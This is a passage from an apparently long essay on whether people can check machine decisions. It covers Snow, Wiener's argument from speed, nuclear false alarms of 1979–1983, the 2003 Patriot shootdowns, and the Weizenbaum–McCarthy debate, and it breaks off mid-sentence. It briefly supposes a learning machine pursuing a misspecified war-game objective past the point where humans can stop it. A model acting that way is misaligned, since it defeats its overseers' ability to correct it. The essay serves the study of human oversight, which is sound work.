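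Using a person this way has drawbacks. The person has to work through all 10,000 cases without seeing the machine's answers, because someone who has seen them may simply agree. Disagreements then have to be settled some other way, such as by telephoning the customer. A second machine might also be better than a person at flagging errors. If it too got 1% wrong, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first machine's, the two would disagree in only 198 cases, which would include 99 of the first machine's 100 errors.

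The weak point is the assumption that the mistakes are unrelated. Two machines built in the same way from the same records are likely to share some faults, much as the Air Staff's bombing forecasts and Lindemann's all relied on damage to British cities. A person with other sources of information may be a better check than a second machine, even if the person makes more mistakes. The second premise therefore requires only that people know or notice something that every available machine misses, even if they are no cleverer than the machines. This could stop being true in one field long before it does in another.

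#### Can the checkers understand enough?

The claim that citizens cannot understand the systems that govern them is usually a reason for alarm, and so a reason to want a check on those systems. But if the claim is true, citizens cannot provide that check. Anyone who accepts Toulmin's "could never be" must therefore rule out citizens' own judgement as one of the remedies.

One way out is to leave the checking to the people who do understand, which is what Snow wanted when he called for more scientists in government. That again relies on a small group, though perhaps a better one. The other is to rely on people like the bank's customer, who can recognise a wrong answer from what they already know, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about the effect a hydrogen bomb policy will have in twenty years.

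Snow does not discuss the harm that checkers can do by overturning correct decisions. His Harvard stories bring to mind a critic like Tizard, whose corrections improved the estimate, but a government that listens to critics will also hear from some who make its estimates worse.

#### Can they act?

The fourth premise holds better in some cases than in others. Snow's bank customer can ring the bank, which has its own reasons for correcting an error in her favour. She is in a much weaker position if a central government holds the false record, because she may never see it and the official she reaches may have no power to change it. Even a simple computer can weaken a check in this way, by moving the record out of reach of the person who knows it is wrong.

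Snow did consider time, but on a scale of years. He told his audience that they had two or three years before they felt the full effects of the computer, and perhaps five to ten before biologists learned to control some of heredity, so they had no excuse for being caught by surprise. Such a warning might help a parliament pass a law, but it does not help an operator who has a minute to decide whether to believe what is on a screen.

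#### Do many people need to be able to judge?

The last premise repeats the spread claim and adds a reason. Lindemann's influence over Churchill is some evidence for that reason, but in 1935 a committee of a few scientists had been enough to stop Lindemann. This suggests that a decision needs more than one competent person and that a dozen might be enough, but it does not show that a whole society has to be able to judge.

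Snow seems not to have held the strong version of this premise, at least in Philadelphia. If a viable society needs most of its members to be used to weighing difficult questions, then a society in which 80% have little demanding work is in serious danger. Snow described such a society and said that he would accept it, and his worry was that its people would be bored.

Snow might have said more about the free time of the underemployed. Checking decisions takes time, and they would have plenty. They could read official reports, sit on juries and attend hearings that busy managers would skip. But they might not do this well after years without difficult work, since people who seldom make hard decisions may get worse at making them. Spare time also would not give them access to secret papers.

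#### If the machines stop being limited

Someone who thinks Simon or the ambitious physicists will eventually be right can still defend a human check on grounds of legitimacy, even if people catch no errors that machines miss. The checker must understand the decision well enough to explain it and have the authority to change it, but need not be better than the machine at anything.

Snow came close to this point when he worried that people might feel society was not theirs. He attributed the feeling to having too little to do. But people with full-time jobs may also feel it if they have no say in the decisions that govern them, and finding them a purpose would not address that complaint.

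### Planning and power

Snow collected his lectures and essays in *Public Affairs* in 1971. Casey (1971), reviewing the book for The Spectator, found its tone "oracular, weighty and rather self-important". In 1972 The New York Review of Books published a more substantial criticism, which is also relevant to the case for a human check.

Snow had written that technology was the only weapon against the bad effects of technology. The reviewer thought this at best half true. Writers such as John Ruskin and William Morris, whom Snow dismissed, had opposed those effects by expressing disgust at them, and had slowly influenced opinion and policy. Their protests were a kind of check that did not require technical knowledge. Ruskin could see that a mill town was ugly and that many of its residents were miserable without knowing how to run a cotton mill.

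The reviewer next argued that technologies compete for money and skilled people, and that the most useful often lose. Methods at a great Boston hospital improve while outlying places lose their last doctors to it. A village gets an airport and a motorway nearby but loses its trains and buses. More technology will not settle which should come first. Somebody has to set priorities, and doing so for whole populations "implies terrible concentrations of power". The reviewer asked how anyone could limit that power, and complained that Snow did not analyse such planning in political terms. The complaint applies equally to the Philadelphia talk, which presented easier central government mainly as a threat to people's spirits.

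The reviewer also questioned foresight, the quality Snow most valued in scientists, and compared social change to a wave breaking on rocks. The broad pattern recurs, but countless small causes determine the path of the water, and calculating it in advance might be impossible with any means of computation then foreseeable. The reviewer allowed that population forecasts could be useful in outline, but for most other purposes preferred governments to take the short view, dealing with present poverty and the threat of war and avoiding large, centrally directed experiments.

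If this is right about some social forecasts, neither Simon's program nor Snow's scientists would find the answer. A human who reviewed the forecast before anyone acted on it would be no better placed to see that it was wrong. The useful check would have to come later, from people who noticed the results and could get the policy changed.

That supports the spread claim better than the case of Lindemann and Churchill does. Villagers need neither training nor the ministry's figures to know that their bus no longer comes. A government that wants to learn of its mistakes in this way needs many people who can recognise a bad result and complain effectively. But the method is useful only where there is time to change course, so it suits a decision about buses much better than the decisions about nuclear weapons with which Snow began.

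## Missile warnings and Norbert Wiener's argument from speed

People who notice a bad result can correct it only if it arrives slowly enough. Norbert Wiener had named and largely founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He argued that machines would often be too fast for people to correct in this way, a year before he was due to reply to Snow at MIT.

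### The machine that beat its programmer

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued against the common reassurance that people can always step in and change what a machine does because nothing can come out of it that somebody has not put in. His counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts).

The simplest program of this kind gives a numerical weight to each feature of a position, such as extra pieces or freedom to move, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops now and then to study past games, works out which weights would have best fitted the wins and losses, and uses those from then on. Suppose it starts by valuing an extra piece at 3 points and control of the centre at 1. If it keeps losing games in which it was a piece ahead but had given up the centre, it will raise the value of the centre. The programmer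 who chose the original weights may no longer be able to guess its next move. According to Wiener, such machines could clearly beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, although they were still clumsy at finishing a won game.

His argument from there runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine that learns may adopt strategies that its makers did not foresee.
2. It acts faster than people can follow, even if it is no more intelligent than they are.
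3. People may be able to work out what it is doing, but perhaps only after it has finished.
4. Until they have worked it out, they may not know that they ought to switch it off.
5. If the machine's actions are irreversible, their criticism comes too late to prevent the harm.

Wiener was willing to grant that people could understand any machine sooner or later, so his objection is about time. Let $T$ be the time before the harm becomes irreversible, and let $n$, $u$ and $a$ be the times people need to notice that something is wrong, to understand it and to act. A check works only if

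$$n + u + a < T.$$

A faster machine reduces $T$ but does not change the other three. A better off switch reduces only $a$, which may already be the smallest. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

Wiener also gave an example that involves no machine intelligence. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. This moves human judgement to the design stage, where somebody has to foresee everything that matters.

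Wiener considered it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to learn from would probably leave nobody alive. They would have to learn from war games, and if the scoring rules left out something the country cared about, the machine might choose a course that scored as a victory but destroyed the country.

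Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* later that year. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer also supplied. He did not change his mind, and in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he described the subject as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Much later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he found an earlier article of Wiener's level-headed in contrast to the 1960 paper.

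Wiener's argument from speed does not depend on machines having a will, though he had invited this reply by comparing them to clever slaves who end up ruling their masters. The bottle factory has no will, and everything it does comes from its owner's instructions. A checkers program can beat its programmer even though he could, given enough time, trace its every move back to rules he wrote himself.

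### How the American warning system worked

Missile warnings test only part of Wiener's argument. The officers in the cases below had to find a machine's mistake before somebody acted on it, but the computers did not learn, so they could not devise unforeseen strategies. In the nuclear cases, the computers did not launch anything either, and the time limit came from the speed of missiles rather than of computers.

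After two false alarms in June 1980, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members to investigate. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explained that the system checked for every missile twice. Satellites detected the heat of its motor shortly after launch, and ground radars picked up the missile itself some minutes later. Anything else that resembles a rocket flame in satellite data is unlikely to resemble a flying missile on radar.

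The sensors sent their data to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, which analysed it and passed the results to three other command posts. One belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, and the other two served the Pentagon. The satellites and the newest radars also sent their data directly to these three posts.

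When a signal was worrying, the duty officers held a telephone conference. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a second conference brought in more senior officers. A third would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one. Missiles from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from a submarine near the coast could take much less. During another false alarm, which appeared to show a missile launched off Oregon, the White House aide William Odom wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

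### 9 November 1979

Shortly before nine in the morning, screens at NORAD and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, puts the number of missiles at 1,400. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that the pattern matched an all-out strike on American command centres, bombers and missiles. An expert with only the screen to go on would have had good reason to believe the attack was real.

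The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that software simulating an attack, which NORAD was using to test its computers, had got into the live display. NORAD's commander later conceded that his staff could not reproduce exactly how this had happened. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, and many accounts still repeat this, but *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* calls it a distortion.

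*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) passed on a memo in which the defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained the incident to President Carter. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed an inconsistency within a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars and satellites were working normally, and the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites no launches. Brown wrote that the officers had conclusively dismissed the threat in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

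By then at least ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Brown told Carter that nobody had put the nuclear forces on higher alert, but Kimball (2019) writes that the bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown had better information than later writers, but he also had a reason to be reassuring. He concluded that the design put "human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes".

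### 3 June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m., SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, where nobody could see any. The duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed missiles launched from the Soviet Union. Later, a screen at the Pentagon showed missiles from submarines.

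The cause was a faulty 46-cent computer chip. To test its lines, NORAD continuously sent the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's officers could not see the error because they had no display of what their equipment was sending.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the warning was false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers fit no plausible pattern of attack, and different posts were getting different numbers. Officers who understood what an attack should look like therefore had more reason to doubt the warning than in November, when the false picture was realistic.

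Their judgement did not stop everything at once. The Pacific Command's airborne command post had been preparing to leave as part of the procedure, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. A routine carried out largely by people had continued past the decision that should have ended it, which is close to what Wiener feared from machines. The flight did no harm, but Soviet officers might have noticed such a movement on a tenser night.

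A famous story is probably about this alarm. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, recalled that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning with news of a Soviet attack. In a second call, Odom said there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski believed that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. Brzezinski had not woken his wife, since he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. Gates's account mentions exercise tapes, which points to November 1979, but Kimball dates the calls to 3 June. The June date fits the time of the calls much better, and 2,200 is the sort of number the faulty chip produced.

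### 26 September 1983

Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker near Moscow from which the Soviet Union monitored its early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight the system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. It rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that no rule limited how long he could think, but that every second he delayed took time away from the country's leaders (BBC, *Stanislav Petrov*).

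The satellites had registered sunlight as rocket flames. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, explains that they viewed the edge of the Earth from a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. This was meant to prevent false alarms from clouds and snow. That night the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected as much sunlight as possible into the sensor. The system was only a year old, and the alignment may not have occurred before.

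Petrov's orders were to pass the warning on, but he decided to treat it as false. His superiors had always told him to expect an overwhelming strike, and he reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles. According to RFE/RL, he also distrusted the new system, and after some minutes the ground radars had still not confirmed any launches. The radars were his only independent evidence, and they could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, so he had to wait.

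His main argument was good, but it depended on luck. If the clouds had looked like five hundred missiles instead of five, the same reasoning would have led him to believe the alarm.

PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) examines whether the popular story that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is true. He could report an attack but not order a launch, and his superiors might well have dismissed his report. Soviet planners had also organised their forces mainly to survive an attack and then retaliate, so a warning alone was less likely to lead to a launch than the story implies. Petrov made a difficult decision well, but nobody knows how much it changed the outcome.

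### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Crews of Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and incoming missiles, had much less time. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

In the first case the computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew sent it an electronic request to identify itself and got no answer, probably because the aircraft's equipment had failed. The crew's own communications equipment had not arrived from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of air traffic that other units had. A British military inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later noted that the Patriot operated largely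 automatically and that its operators had been taught to trust the software.

The crew that fired on the Tornado had very little other evidence to ignore, so "automation bias" is probably the wrong name for their mistake. They had asked for independent information and received no reply, which seemed to confirm the computer's warning. They also believed that the missile was aimed at them, so they might have died if they had waited.

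### Comparing the cases

| | Time | Understanding | Independent information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Six to eight minutes to dismiss the alarm | The display looked like a real attack | Satellites and radars showed no attack | Officers could end the alert |
| June 1980 | A few minutes | The numbers made no sense | Sensors showed nothing, and the screens disagreed | Officers could end the alert |
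| September 1983 | Some minutes, with no fixed limit | Five missiles made an unlikely attack | Ground radars, after a delay | Petrov could withhold a report, against his orders |
| Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | The crew had trained on general types of threat | Almost none | The crew could hold fire |

Authority does not explain the different outcomes, because somebody had the authority to stop the process in every case, including the one in which two airmen died. Independent information seems to matter most. In 1979 it showed that a convincing picture of an attack was false, when understanding alone might have misled the officers. Time matters partly because such information takes time to arrive. Five minutes gave Petrov's radars time to detect any missiles, but those who shot down the Tornado might have learned little from five more minutes with the same screen and no working link to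 anyone else.

This supports Wiener's point that the power to stop a machine is useless without information about when to use it. It also shows that engineers can reduce the problem without slowing the machine. After the June alarms, NORAD installed a display of its outgoing messages and stopped using blank attack warnings to test its lines. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. These changes reduced the time needed to notice a fault. However, the four cases differ in too many ways to show how much each condition matters, and no display would have helped the Tornado if the battery had no connection to the network.

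In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), GAO, Congress's audit agency, judged that the November and June failures had been preventable. A new $16 million test centre, built away from the live system, was meant to stop test data from getting into the live system again. But the auditors also warned that no designer could allow for every exception.

### The alarms that people remember

The nuclear cases can make human checks look more reliable than they are, because every false alarm that anyone can study ended without nuclear war, whether the officers were excellent or merely lucky. If a check had failed badly enough, there might be nobody left to study it. The Patriot cases are biased in the opposite direction, since an inquiry follows when a crew shoots down a friendly aircraft, but hardly anyone outside the unit hears about a crew that rightly held its fire.

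Most of the successful checks were too dull to remember. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences on possible threats to North America and 3,703 routine ones between January 1979 and June 1980, and the officers handled all of them without disaster. This record rules out only an extremely dangerous system. If each of the 147 threat conferences had the same independent chance $p$ of ending in catastrophe, the chance of getting through them all would be $(1-p)^{147}$, which is still 5% when $p$ is about 2%. At nearly 100 such conferences a year, a 2% risk would mean about two catastrophes a year. The decades of peace since then are better evidence, though they suffer from the same selection effect.

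The record also offers plenty of evidence that officers can correct false warnings, but none about how often they would wrongly overturn a true one, because none of these warnings was of a real attack. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have been right every time. The two senators had a similar worry. They noticed some confusion after the officers had recognised the June data as false, and wondered whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with stray data.

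Even so, they thought that the United States had come nowhere near starting a war in June, and that the human part of the system had worked. GAO wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". The two judgements are compatible, but GAO's is less reassuring. Brown had also become more concerned, and after the incidents of May and June he told Carter that he considered the situation very serious.

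According to the National Security Archive, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the outcome could have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. The first coincidence was plausible. On 15 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and one of them seemed to be on a path that could reach the United States. If the chip had failed that day, the sensors would have shown real missiles, and the officers would have lost their best reason to doubt the warning.

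### Promises to keep humans in control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not said this publicly before. The next month Congress put a similar principle into its annual defence act. In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using artificial intelligence in nuclear command and control. The Lima statement is a political commitment with no means of verification, and the General Assembly cannot bind the countries that own the weapons.

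The promise made in Lima protects the authority to decide, which was present in all the cases above, but it does not guarantee the president a set amount of time or a second source of information. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, thought that American safeguards had already weakened in the late 1970s, when war plans began to include launching missiles while an attack was still under way. A president who follows such a plan controls the decision but has very little time to find out whether the warning is true.

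Perimeter, a Soviet system designed for a war in which the leadership had been killed, was barely under human control. If contact with the leaders had ceased and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles. The officers could refuse, but they would have had almost no way to learn anything beyond what the system showed them.

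Artificial intelligence could put a president in a similar position before anything had exploded. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people usually do not know how such a system reaches its conclusions, and so cannot be certain that its assessment is right. In 1979 and 1980 the officers did not need to know how NORAD's computers worked, because they could compare the results with data from the satellites and radars. If a future program combined all the sensor data into a single assessment and the officers saw only that, they would have nothing to compare it with.

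## Joseph Weizenbaum's case against handing over judgement, and the replies

For many decisions, there is nothing like NORAD's radars to check a computer's answer against. No instrument shows whether a prison sentence is just or whether a therapist understands a patient. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought people should make such decisions themselves. He came to this view after writing a program that seemed to hold a conversation.

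### ELIZA

Weizenbaum described the program, ELIZA, in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns a patient's remarks back into questions, a role that takes hardly any knowledge of the world. It handled each typed sentence in roughly this way:

- Find a keyword, such as "my" or "mother".
- Match the words around it to a stored pattern.
- Swap the pronouns, so that "my" becomes "your" and "me" becomes "you".
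- Insert the result into a stored reply, or print a stock phrase if there is no keyword.

The Guardian's *'A certain danger lurks there'* (2023) includes a sample conversation in which a user types that her boyfriend made her come here, and ELIZA prints "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". When she adds that he says she is depressed, it prints that it is sorry to hear that. ELIZA needs no information about boyfriends or depression to produce either reply.

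The University of St Andrews' lecture slide *Joseph Weizenbaum* lists the reactions to ELIZA that shocked Weizenbaum. People wanted to talk to the program in private, therapists suggested automated therapy, and some people believed that the program had solved the problem of understanding language. The wish for privacy may mean little, since people also want privacy for a diary without supposing that it understands them. The therapists' suggestion is more serious, because they knew what therapy involves and still thought that such a program might provide it.

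Weizenbaum was already interested in the illusion in 1962, when he published an article on how to make a computer appear intelligent. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) contrasts this with the aim of the mathematician Alan Turing, who wanted to know whether a machine could learn to imitate human intelligence, and whose original test excluded machines built specially to pass it. On that reading, ELIZA is evidence of how readily people credit a machine with understanding, but provides little evidence of what machines can do.

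People still do this readily. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* reports that when ChatGPT gained a voice, OpenAI's head of safety described having a "quite emotional, personal conversation" with it. ChatGPT can do far more than ELIZA, but if both can make people feel understood, people can't tell from that feeling whether either program understands anything. A patient who has only that feeling to go on is therefore a poor check on a therapy program.

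### Programs that nobody understands

Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) contains two arguments that are easy to confuse. One is that when an organisation builds a large program, different people alter it over many years, each fixing the fault in front of them, until nobody understands the whole program.

The same thing could happen to the program that decides Mrs Hale's heating allowance. Clerks complain that it refuses people whose income is missing, so a programmer makes it treat a blank as zero. Two years later, to catch typing errors like the £90,000, another programmer makes it blank out any income above £60,000 until a clerk confirms it. Each change is sensible, but together they give the allowance to an 80-year-old banker who really does have £90,000 a year, because the program blanks out his income and then treats the blank as zero.

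A program with $k$ such changes contains

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

pairs that might interfere with each other. That is 4,950 pairs for 100 changes and 499,500 for 1,000. Most will be harmless, but somebody has to know which are not, and the programmers who might have known have often left.

Weizenbaum concluded that nobody can answer for what a program does if nobody understands it. However, a dog's owner is answerable when it bites, even without understanding its brain. Similarly, a ministry can compensate Mrs Hale for a wrong refusal even if nobody there understands its program. But it cannot tell her why she was refused, or assure her neighbour that it will not happen again. The lack of understanding therefore does not rule out liability, but it does undermine explanation and correction, which a check needs.

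Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, summarises Weizenbaum's worry that managers and physicians will not feel responsible for decisions that come from a program too complex for anyone to follow. Bruce Buchanan, who had worked on Dendral and Mycin at Stanford, agreed that the obscurity of programs was a great shortcoming, but he thought engineers could reduce it. In his view, a competent manager understands the basis of a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them, and a program is less dangerous if it can show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions.

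This is a good reply for single decisions. Any clerk who had seen the banker's pension statement would spot the fault in a printout that gave his income as zero, without having to understand the other 4,949 pairs. However, somebody has to read the printout, and the banker has no reason to complain.

### Choosing and calculating

Weizenbaum's other argument would apply even to a short program that everyone understood. He distinguished deciding from choosing, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of the book. Deciding is a computation, which somebody could eventually program. Choosing is the product of judgement, which can compare unlike things without converting them to a common number. A clerk who applies the £12,000 limit is deciding in this sense, whereas a judge is choosing when weighing a burglar's sick mother against the fears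 of the burglar's neighbours.

One might object that the judge ends up with a number anyway. A sentence of three years instead of four implies some weighting of the mother against the neighbours, and a statistician with enough of the judge's past sentences could estimate it. The estimate would predict what the judge was likely to do, but it would not show that the judge had calculated, or that the same weighting ought to apply to the next burglar.

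Buchanan, with some misgivings about collapsing 280 pages into a few lines, reconstructed the moral argument like this:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever in human experience language cannot describe.
3. Therefore it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy with them.

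He found the opening premise hard to apply, because we sometimes want others to treat us as anonymous units, as when we vote. The premise about understanding contradicts a founding hope of artificial intelligence. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers wanted to find out whether people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

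In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum repeated a sentence from his book saying that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could attain. But he argued that this intelligence would always be alien to certain human affairs, because a computer would learn from a different kind of life.

Weizenbaum's example was therapy by machine, which he opposed even if it "cured" people. He compared it to prefrontal lobotomy, a brain operation that also "cured" certain disorders. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects, and he thought this image of human beings would do too much harm to human culture. He admitted that a surgeon has to keep a psychological distance to cut into living flesh. But he thought the surgeon should still see the patient as a whole person, and that nobody should push the patient into losing that view.

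### McCarthy's objections

The most forceful reply came from John McCarthy, an organiser of the Dartmouth workshop who by then directed Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. He circulated a draft review in March 1976, and the two men exchanged answers the following month. Part of the exchange, about the politics of the new left and the Defense Department, reflects poorly on both. McCarthy mainly objected that Weizenbaum moralised without saying which harms would follow from the work he condemned. He also complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, which made it hard to find a definite position to test.

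Weizenbaum had called some research obscene, including work towards automated psychiatry. McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, asked how obscenity was defined and how a poor graduate student could be sure of not being guilty of it. The question mattered because once people call a project obscene, others will look for ways to prevent it, and if nobody can state the rule, power goes to whoever claims to interpret it. McCarthy had met such "would-be priests" in encounter groups, the group therapy sessions then in fashion.

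Weizenbaum answered that no priesthood is ever necessary, because people do not need experts to tell them what is right. Buchanan found little comfort in hearing that someone had consulted his conscience, because nobody else knows what it tells him. He also thought it a kind of madness to suppose that decisions about research need no stated reasons, because the public and its representatives cannot make informed decisions unless scientists give reasons.

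McCarthy's charge is not entirely fair, because Weizenbaum did name one harm, the damage to patients' view of themselves. But Weizenbaum offered it as a belief and a fear, with no evidence that it would happen. McCarthy proposed to debate a more exact question, whether it would be immoral to try to write a program that gives psychiatric treatment, with medicine's usual precautions for testing its effectiveness and side effects. He also rejected the comparison with lobotomy. He argued that if the operation destroys essential parts of a personality, it is not a cure, and anyone testing it honestly would count the destruction against it.

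That deals with any harm confined to the people the program treats. It does not deal so easily with harm to a whole culture. Let $m$ be the average wellbeing of patients without the program, $b$ the benefit to those who use it, and $h$ the harm to everybody from living in a society that hands its unhappy members to machines. A trial compares

$$(m + b - h) - (m - h) = b,$$

so it would report the same benefit however large $h$ was. Weizenbaum could therefore say that McCarthy's test would miss what he feared most. The answer has a cost, though, because it removes the harm from the most reliable way of finding out. Somebody would have to compare countries that adopted machine therapy at different times, and such comparisons are hard to interpret.

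McCarthy also challenged Weizenbaum to explain why anyone should refuse a better decision. Suppose human judges convict 30 of every 1,000 innocent defendants, and a program would convict 10. Keeping the human judges would send 20 more innocent people to prison, and an appeal to their dignity as whole persons may not persuade them. Weizenbaum's position is at its weakest here, because guilt is a matter of fact and everyone agrees that convicting innocent people is the error to avoid. His position is stronger on sentencing. Where people disagree about how much mercy a burglar deserves, there may be no agreed standard for calling the program's sentence better, and anyone who calls it better has already partly decided how much mercy to show.

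McCarthy also argued that when somebody puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, the fault to criticise is in the assumptions, not in rationality. That fits Lindemann's bombing paper well, but it works only if somebody can find the assumptions, which is difficult in the much-patched program. He answered the claim that computers must remain alien by pointing out that people who are deaf, dumb and blind develop views of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. This shows that understanding is possible without some important senses, but it shows much less about a machine that has never had the parents, body and fear of death that these people have.

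McCarthy also conceded some points to Weizenbaum. He supported no existing therapy program and thought work on one premature until people understood mental processes better. More moderate readers criticized the book's manner more than its subject. *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), a set of notes that McCarthy received from MIT, found important concerns behind the book's "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations". The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, called the book a mosaic of well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading.

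### If the machines improve

The argument about choosing still holds as machines improve, provided that it rests on what people owe one another. Weizenbaum accepted from the beginning that the machine might do well. But acting on the argument does more harm as machines improve, since more people suffer from each refusal to use them. If a program saved one innocent defendant in 10,000, a society might easily decide to keep its human judges, but if it saved 20 in 1,000, the society would need a very good reason to keep them.

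The claim that machines are alien is easier to refute, because it suggests that they will fail at certain human matters. Weizenbaum seems to have relied on such a prediction in 1983, when he reviewed a book about Japan's project to build a new generation of intelligent computers. In The New York Review of Books, he called the project's prospects of full success very dim if words like "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who wrote the book, replied there and called him "the Torquemada of computing". The moral argument is stronger without a forecast about performance, which can turn out wrong.

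The argument from incomprehensible programs is less secure, because it depends on how programs are built. A more capable program may be harder to understand. A neural network, for example, has no patches to trace. But a more capable program may also be good at finding the two changes that gave the banker his allowance and explaining them to a clerk, who would need some way of checking the explanation. If a system's record were good enough, people might accept it without understanding it, as doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing why they work. That would satisfy someone who wants accuracy, but it would not give Mrs Hale an explanation if she asked for one.

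### Recent work on understanding and delegation

*Can machines think efficiently?* (2025) compares machines with people partly by the energy they use. One objection is that this seems to favour replacing any person who is less efficient. The paper, which like Weizenbaum uses therapy as its example, replies that people will always want contact with other people, however much energy that takes. This is a weaker claim than Weizenbaum's because it gives no reason to object to a machine therapist for patients who prefer one, and those were the patients who worried him.

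*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) gives more direct support to the premise that computers lack understanding. It draws on the computer scientist Terry Winograd and the Chilean engineer and politician Fernando Flores, who argued in 1986 that a computation has no meaning apart from the human activity it is used in. On this view, a computer "enacts patterns specified by humans" and understands nothing. That description fits ELIZA better than a program that has learned strategies its makers did not foresee. Even if it is true of every machine, Weizenbaum's conclusion also requires showing that some decisions are defective unless whoever makes them understands them. A thermometer does not understand fever, and nobody thinks it wrong to use one. The view may be more useful in deciding who is responsible, because if a program's output has meaning only through how people use it, those people can hardly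 blame the program.

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) is about mathematical proofs by machines, but it draws on a general idea from the philosophers Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno. They measured power by the ability to have things done in one's stead, and thought this ability "the vehicle of both progress and regression". Applied to judgement, the idea is a reason for caution even if the machine has no faults. An official who lets a program decide every hard case gains power over more cases but gets less practice at deciding them. Still, people have always delegated to lawyers and doctors without obvious ruin, so the danger probably depends on how much they hand over and whether anyone stays in practice.

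### Mowshowitz and the office

Mowshowitz, in his 1977 lecture, thought that organisations usually handed over judgement without anyone facing the choice, whereas the arguments above treat it as something a person might consider and refuse. He reasoned that computers could in principle support very different kinds of organisation, including ones that share power widely. Since they were in practice strengthening control from the top, he looked for the cause in bureaucracy. Factories had split the craftsman's work into simple steps and given them to machines, and offices were now doing the same with decisions.

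Questions of policy become questions of technique in the process. Mowshowitz recalled that during the Vietnam War the public was told that foreign policy required special knowledge and that average citizens could not be expected to judge it. This use of the understanding claim to exclude citizens did not depend on computers.

His main example was welfare. In outline it goes as follows, with invented numbers for a single office:

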